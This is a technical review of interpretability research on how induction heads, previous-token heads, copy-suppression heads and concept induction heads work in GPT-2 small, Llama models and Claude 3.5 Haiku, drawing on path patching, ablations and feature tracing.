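Changing one route at a time shows that a route matters, but not how much of a behaviour the known routes explain together. To measure this, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, instead listed every route they hypothesised to matter and fed all the other routes from an unrelated text.

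To do this, they give each route its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running stream. Written out in full, it computes

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

Normally all four copies are the same text. If the second layer ignores the first layer's output, $x_3$ can come from another text without changing the result.

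Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested induction this way in a two-layer attention-only model, not in GPT-2. The model has eight heads per layer, like the one in Redwood Research's causal scrubbing experiment. They studied one previous-token head and two induction heads. They measured the absolute change in loss at every token and compared it with the change when both induction heads ran on an unrelated text.

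| Routes counted as important | Share of the effect explained |
|---|---|
| The standard circuit only | 28.2% |
| Also other first-layer heads that pass on the same tokens | 48.6% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 55.2% |
| Also each candidate's own token, for the keys of one induction head | 73.5% |

The first three rows show much the same pattern as the causal scrubbing results, which ran from 35% to 89%. The figures here are lower partly because they use absolute changes in loss, which don't cancel out. If a replacement raises the loss by 0.2 at one token and lowers it by 0.2 at another, the average loss does not change, but the absolute changes add up to 0.4. Redwood Research also scored only tokens where induction tends to help, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored all tokens.

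The last row covers a behavior called parroting, in which one of the two induction heads also attends to tokens that tend to recur, such as names, regardless of what came before them. This adds a term to the attention score that depends on the candidate token itself. The hand-built circuit lacked this term, so much of the remaining gap in the third row came from omitting this second behavior rather than from a mistake about induction.

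Separate figures for two kinds of token support this reading. Without the last row's routes, the published errors imply that the hypothesis explains about 76% of the effect where induction helps, but only 46% where copying any earlier token helps. (The same set of figures implies 44% for the whole dataset instead of 55.2%, so the exact shares are uncertain.)

A high share shows that the listed routes are sufficient, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. If five heads do the same job and any three of them are enough, a hypothesis that names only three could explain everything. The same limit would apply to a test in GPT-2 small, which has several induction heads.

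The choice of replacement text also determines what the test can detect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts that end in a number and a hyphen, which the model follows with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, while giving the head a different number left it at 88.0%. The head probably helps recognise that a number is there, which swapping one number for another cannot reveal. Similarly, swapping in three unrelated names tests for the effects of repetition, but not for anything that all names have in common.

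### How many dimensions carry the key signal

If head 4.11 feeds head 5.5, the connection should be detectable in their weights. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) began by using the composition score of Elhage and colleagues to look for such connections in GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

They then split each head's matrix into 64 components with the singular value decomposition:

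$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\, u_k v_k^\top .$$

Each component reads from a single direction, $v_k$, and writes to a single direction, $u_k$, with strength $s_k$. Its composition score with a later head's matrix $W$ reduces to $\lVert W u_k \rVert / \lVert W \rVert_F$, which measures how strongly the later head responds to $u_k$.

For some pairs of heads, the signal occupies only one or two dimensions of the residual stream. One component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average for its effect on the queries of head 9.9, one of the heads that copy "Mary". The duplicate-token head 3.0 reached the values of later heads mainly through two components.

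No component of the key signal from 4.11 to 5.5 stood out, so Merullo and colleagues report evidence of low-dimensional channels for queries and values but not for keys. They tested K-composition on only this pair.

The difference makes sense, given what each signal has to convey. Head 8.6 helps to indicate which of two names to avoid, and a single number can do that. The key signal has to distinguish about 50,000 tokens. In one dimension, the match score is the product of two numbers, so every query with a positive number matches the same key best. In two dimensions, the tokens could lie evenly around a circle, and each would match itself best. But its neighbours would score about 0.99999999 times as much, so a sharp match needs many more dimensions.

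If head 5.5 read 64 directions with equal strength, a component of head 4.11 that pointed along any of them would score $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$, and none would stand out. But a dozen moderately important components might look much the same, and the calculation leaves out the feed-forward block between the two heads, so the absence of outliers does not prove that the signal uses all 64 directions.

### One matching token or two

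Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are in the same layer and both continue repeated text, but Kissane and colleagues found that they respond to matches of different lengths.

The first hint that head 5.1 matches a prefix of two or more tokens came from sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Kissane and colleagues trained one for each layer on the combined outputs of its 12 heads. Each learned direction divides into 12 parts, one per head, and the relative length of a part indicates how much that head contributes. For each head, they looked at the texts that activated the ten directions most closely tied to it. Some of the directions for 5.1 were active when at least two tokens in a row had repeated, as in A B C … A B.

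An autoencoder reproduces a layer's output only approximately, and reading examples by hand is subjective. Kissane and colleagues therefore ran four tests that do not use the autoencoders:

- On random tokens with repeats of different lengths, they measured attention to the token that should come next. For 5.1 it rose from less than 0.3 after a one-token match to more than 0.7 after longer ones. For 5.5 it was already 0.7 after one token and rose less steeply.
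- In real text with a match of two or more tokens, they replaced one token so that only the most recent one still matched. The average attention of 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05. That of 5.5 held up at 0.43.
- The direct contribution of 5.1 to the correct logit rose sharply with the length of the match, while that of 5.5 stayed roughly constant.
- In a random sample of training text, they looked at cases where a head gave some token other than the start token at least 0.3 of its attention. These were mostly longer matches for 5.1 and one-token matches for 5.5.

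The second test is the strongest because it changes a single token in natural text and affects the two heads very differently. The standard test on repeated random tokens would barely distinguish them.

This difference may also explain why 5.1 is not among the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. In all 15 of their sentence templates, the token before the second mention of the name differs from the token before the first. Only the name matches, and 5.1 responds weakly to a one-token match.

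These results don't show how head 5.1 compares two tokens, and Kissane and colleagues state that they leave the QK circuits unexplained. When attention drops from 0.55 to 0.05, the odds fall from 1.22 to 0.053, a factor of about 23, so matching the second token adds about $\ln 23 \approx 3.1$ to the attention score. This estimate is approximate because the published values are averages. A circuit that scores each token separately and adds the results, like the one D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues describe for Markov chains, could therefore produce the drop without a special rule for complete matches.

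Such a circuit needs A at the final B, for the query, and at C, for the key. Of the two known previous-token heads, 2.2 could copy A to B's position, and 4.11 could then copy both B and that record of A to C. Akyürek and colleagues saw two previous-token heads in successive layers of a model that matches two tokens. Alternatively, a head that attends to several recent tokens could supply A, or a feed-forward block could combine "A then B" into one feature. Path patching could help decide between these possibilities by replacing the record of A in head 5.1's queries alone, then in its keys alone, and tracing which earlier heads the effect depends on.

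Not every model has a separate induction head for each prefix length. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that their explanation of a two-layer model improved when they let both induction heads use the last three tokens, and they did not report that the heads specialized by length.

### Heads that lower the probability of repeated tokens

Wang and colleagues also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that attended to the correct name and *lowered* its logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that 10.7 does this more generally. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, 10.7 attends to the earlier copy and reduces the prediction. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

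On repeated text, this rule produces the same attention map as an induction head, so a head can score high on prefix matching without comparing prefixes. After A B … A, the induction heads raise the logit of B. Head 10.7 then finds B among the predictions and attends to the earlier B. The key only has to encode B's own identity, so no previous-token head has to write to it, and the query carries the prediction that earlier heads have made. This is Q-composition, although it involves no arithmetic on positions.

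Olsson and colleagues found some heads that match prefixes but make the attended token less likely, and McDougall and colleagues count these as cases of the same behaviour. McDougall and colleagues' detailed evidence is for GPT-2 small, so the heads in Olsson's larger models may be wired differently.

The weights of head 10.7 support the rule. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes its logit one of the ten that fall the most. McDougall and colleagues examined the matching by using each token's output direction as the query and comparing it with keys computed from the tokens' embeddings after the first feed-forward block. In 95.7% of cases, the highest-scoring key came from the same token as the query.

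To measure how much of the head's behaviour the rule covers on web text, they kept only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered the attended token's own logit. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the predictions. Restricting only the attention preserved 95.2%, and restricting only the output preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained effect is in the head's output. The rule does not predict exactly when or how strongly suppression occurs.

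Suppression makes ablations harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy "Mary", the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of that compensation to heads 10.7 and 11.10, which had a weaker prediction to suppress.

Removing an induction head should have a similar effect. Suppose the induction heads together add 4 to the logit of B, and head 10.7 cancels a quarter of whatever they add. Removing heads that contributed 2 then lowers the logit by only 1.5, so the ablation underestimates their contribution by a quarter.

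## Large language models: words of several tokens and traces through features

Path patching in GPT-2 small traced a signal from two previous-token heads to the keys of the induction heads. Most research on larger models examines only how the heads behave, as *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* acknowledges in a footnote about its own induction heads. Olsson and colleagues published scores and attention maps for the three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model, but not their wiring. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies a head in Gemma-2-2B with an induction score of 0.94, the highest of the model's 208 heads, but notes that nobody has catalogued Gemma's circuits, so there was nothing to check the result against.

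### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Splitting attention scores by source, as Elhage and colleagues did in the two-layer model, becomes unmanageable in a deep model, where feed-forward blocks also write to the residual stream. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split the score by content instead. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The stream at position $i$ then becomes

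$$x_i = c + \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + e_i ,$$

where $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $f_a(i)$ is how active it is at that position, $c$ is a constant, and $e_i$ is whatever the autoencoder missed. Putting this into the attention score (without its constant factor) gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b \;+\; \text{terms with } c \text{ or } e .$$

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position. Sorting the terms by size gives a list of what the head matched. In the hand-built circuit, the list for B would have a single entry that pairs "current token is A" with "previous token was A", and its value would be β.

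The list explains a score but not the attention weight, so Kamath and colleagues have to look by hand for competition from other positions.

They also calculate how much each head contributes to carrying a feature from one position to another. If feature $s$ at position $j$ feeds feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, head $h$ contributes

$$f_s(j)\, f_t(i)\; \big(d_t^\top W^h_{OV}\, d_s\big)\, A^h_{ij} .$$

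They do this only between neighbouring layers. Over five layers with 32 heads each, a signal that either passes through one head or skips them all at each layer has 33⁵ possible routes, about 39 million. Working one layer at a time avoids searching all these routes, but the links through feed-forward blocks are then approximations that may hold only for the prompt being studied.

### Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary Sue

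Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found that a small set of heads carries "Sally" features from the first "Sally" to the second "Aunt". The scores of these heads combine two searches, one for any name and one for names of aunts or uncles.

The standard circuit requires a record at "Sally" of the token before it. Another group of heads creates this record by reading "Aunt" features at the first "Aunt" and writing "last token was Aunt" features at "Sally".

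The keys of the induction heads, however, contain a broader feature, "name of an aunt or uncle", which would also fit "Bob" in "Uncle Bob". Because the prompt has only one name, a broad match is enough, so the example doesn't show whether these heads could distinguish an aunt from an uncle.

A second prompt matches the hand-built circuit more closely. The text contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends in "Aunt Mary", and Haiku predicts "Sue". "Mary" in the query interacts with "token after 'Mary'" in the key. The aunt-or-uncle features in the query and key also interact with each other, while the cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature, contribute little.

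The missing cross terms mean that the head makes at least two separate comparisons. If it compared the positions along a single direction, each term would be the product of one number for the query feature and one for the key feature. If the "Mary" pair then added 3 to the score and the aunt-or-uncle pair added 2, the two cross terms would multiply to 6, so they could not both be small.

To test the first example causally, Kamath and colleagues picked the 3–10% of heads that did most to carry "Sally" forward. They removed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" from only those heads' attention scores. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

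This is good evidence that the key feature matters in this prompt. It does not show how much the feature depends on the earlier heads, because Kamath and colleagues do not report removing "last token was Aunt", or the heads that write it, to see whether the later heads still find "Sally".

The earlier heads' attention scores come mostly from a "first name" feature in the query and a "title preceding name" feature in the key, so "Sally" attends to the title "Aunt". These heads are therefore also not plain previous-token heads. The analysis leaves out position. Kamath and colleagues expect position to matter when a text contains several titled names, since each name should attend to the nearest title.

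### Matching sounds instead of tokens

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, examined single heads of the same model across ordinary text. It describes a copying induction head as typically matching "current token is X" in the query with "token after X" in the key. Early-layer induction heads often copy literally in this way, while those in the middle layers match more loosely, for instance between languages or between the first items of two lists.

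One head of the looser kind matches rhymes. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main query feature is an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature is a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies as usual, turning the feature "current token is a line break" into "say a line break".

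The rhyming head has the form that Olsson and colleagues proposed for abstract matching. Its key still represents what came just before, but by its sound. But this evidence comes from one head on selected examples, and the attributions do not identify the earlier component that supplied the information about sound.

### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy words

Many words take several tokens, and a head that copies one token at a time has to copy each of them correctly. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that language models also have heads that copy the whole word at once. They call these concept induction heads, and call the ordinary kind token induction heads.

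Their test for a concept head uses words like "waxwing", which is three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing":

1. Run the model on random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break and the same random tokens again. The next token should be "w".
2. Run it on a second text in which other random tokens replace everything before the line break, so nothing repeats.
3. Copy one head's output at the last random token from the first run into the second, add "w" to the text, and measure how much the probability of "ax" rises.

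A head that helps to predict "ax" before the model has read "w" probably carries more than the next token. The score is the average rise over 1,024 names and phrases. To find token heads, Feucht and colleagues replace the word with additional random tokens and measure the rise for the next token.

Single heads have tiny effects. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b scores 0.0011, a rise of about a tenth of a percentage point, which is about ten times the second-highest score. But the heads at the top of the two rankings are mostly different, and the two scores do not rise together in any model.

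Token heads and concept heads also attend to different places. If a text contains "the windowpane", with "windowpane" split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", then at the next "the" a token head attends to "window" and a concept head to "ane", though some heads do both. Across the heads of Llama-2-7b, the token score correlates with attention to the next token (0.63), and the concept score correlates with attention to the word's last token (0.44).

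The standard circuit can explain the token heads, but it needs an addition to explain the concept heads. To find "ane" from "the", a head needs a key at "ane" that encodes "the", which is three places back. A previous-token head would have copied only "p" there. Several such heads in successive layers could pass "the" along the word, or one head could attend directly to the token before the word.

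Alternatively, the concept heads may match no prefix in this test. The inserted word was the only real multi-token word among random tokens, so a head that attended to the end of any such word would also have scored well. Feucht and colleagues did not trace what feeds the keys of either kind of head.

### What removing each kind of head did

For the ablations, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words and then the start of a second list, which repeated the words or translated them into English. In other versions, the models had to give synonyms or antonyms, or copy random tokens. The researchers replaced the outputs of the top heads in each ranking with each head's average output over unrelated documents. This had the following effects in Llama-2-7b.

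| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | little change |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | little change | accuracy drops |

A model can still copy English words after either ablation because each kind of head can do it. These lists are also better evidence of matching than the concept score, since a model has to choose the right word out of ten.

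Without its top 32 token heads, about 3% of all its heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. It kept the phrases "fiery orb" and "opalescent light" but changed their order. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension.

The separation between concept heads and token heads is less clean in some other cases. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved much like Llama-2-7b, except that removing concept heads in OLMo-2-7b also harmed the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads harmed translation as well. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but they note that Pythia trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and suggest that its two kinds of copying may not have fully separated. In Llama-2-7b, the difference shrank for single-token words.

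The concept heads seem to write something close to a word's meaning. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b while it translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to output the Chinese translation of the Spanish word.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) found supporting evidence in the heads' weights in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. They passed Llama-2-7b's activations through the weights of the concept heads, then solved analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing by adding and subtracting vectors. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 47% on the raw activations. The weights of the token heads worked instead for word forms, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. These results concern what the heads copy, not how they find the place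 to copy from.

### Removing previous-token heads from open models

Almost all open language models now use rotary attention, as *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) notes. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) cites work showing that Gemma-7B uses the fastest rotations to build heads that attend by position. The question is whether the induction heads in such models depend on previous-token heads.

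Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, measured induction after setting the outputs of eight or nine previous-token heads to zero. For comparison, Xu did the same to the same number of random heads in the same layers. Each of the 2,000 test texts had 256 tokens, with one random pair A B among other tokens and A again at the end. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was B.

| Model | Intact | Previous-token heads removed | Random heads removed |
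|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE (1 billion of 7 billion parameters active) | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Pythia gives the clearest result. Its correct answers fell from 81 to zero, while removing random heads made no real difference. OLMo started with only 20 correct answers, and removing random heads more than doubled them, so its numbers are noisy. In OLMoE, removing random heads accounts for 3.5 of the 4.5 points lost.

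The accuracies are far above chance, which is about 0.01%, but they are low for models with strong induction heads. This may be partly because only a single token matches, and some induction heads respond mainly to longer matches. The ablation also removes whole heads, so it could affect the prediction through some route other than the induction heads' keys.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on sequences built from a few fixed chunks, such as "b c a" and "c b a", in random order. The token c is followed by a in the first chunk and by b in the second, so a model needs more than the current token to predict the next one. With all their induction heads removed, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance.

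In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, head 13-4 (layer 13, head 4) attends to the previous token, and 14-3, in the next layer, is an induction head. When Saanum and colleagues removed 13-4, 14-3 still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one earlier in the text, which suggests that 13-4 is not its only source of information about which tokens those are. But its preference for those in the right kind of chunk almost disappeared.

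Other heads must therefore supply 14-3 with the identity of the token before each position, while 13-4 contributes information about the wider context. Head 13-4 can do this by attending only one place back, because the previous position already contains traces of the tokens before it. A linear probe on 13-4's output could detect with over 90% accuracy whether the current chunk was the same as the one before.

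The two layers are adjacent, so the change could reach 14-3 only directly or through one feed-forward block. But the change affected the queries and keys together, so the experiment does not show which of them carried the context.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) added previous-token information instead of removing it. The researchers took the output of layer 4 from a partly trained model and inserted it into the same model before any training. The partly trained model had previous-token heads but no strong prefix matching up to that layer. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. So some heads with random weights can make slight use of previous-token information, although the inserted output also contained everything else the early layers had computed.

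None of these experiments changes only what previous-token heads contribute to an induction head's keys. Cheng and colleagues restored single keys in Qwen3.5-4B and recovered nearly the whole effect, but most of the local layers in that hybrid model are recurrent. The direct test is still missing for an ordinary rotary transformer with billions of parameters.

### Why the connection is hard to isolate

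When many heads carry the same record, removing one of them often has little effect, as in the small model of Singh and colleagues. Suppose eight previous-token heads contribute equally to the matching position's score of 10 in a text of 1,000 tokens, where all other positions score 0. The matching position gets 96% of the attention. This falls to 86% without one of the eight heads and to 13% without four.

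Later heads can also compensate for the loss of earlier ones. Kamath and colleagues suspect this is why they had to alter so many heads in Haiku. When they held the attention of all the other heads fixed, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many.

Feed-forward blocks pose a different problem, because they can turn the record into something else before the induction head reads it. A block could combine "last token was Aunt" with "first name" into "name of an aunt or uncle". Multiplying the weights of the two heads, as Elhage and colleagues did, would miss this connection entirely. Rotary attention complicates the multiplication further, since the score is now

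$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i}\, W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where the rotation $R_{j-i}$ depends on the distance between the two positions. There is no longer one matrix of match scores to examine but a different one for every distance.

Tracing features avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't matter which component wrote a feature. In one text about Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had read the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at "a", and the later head used these features in its keys. This is K-composition in a large model, although the later head is not an induction head. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the weight to 0.08, which confirms the query's role but does not test the earlier head's.

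A single head can also do several unrelated jobs, so removing it changes more than induction. One early head in Haiku attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from each line break to the one before, which helps the model keep track of line width. In the first two cases it attends to the previous token, but in the third it usually doesn't. The feature pairs for the years suggested that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986.
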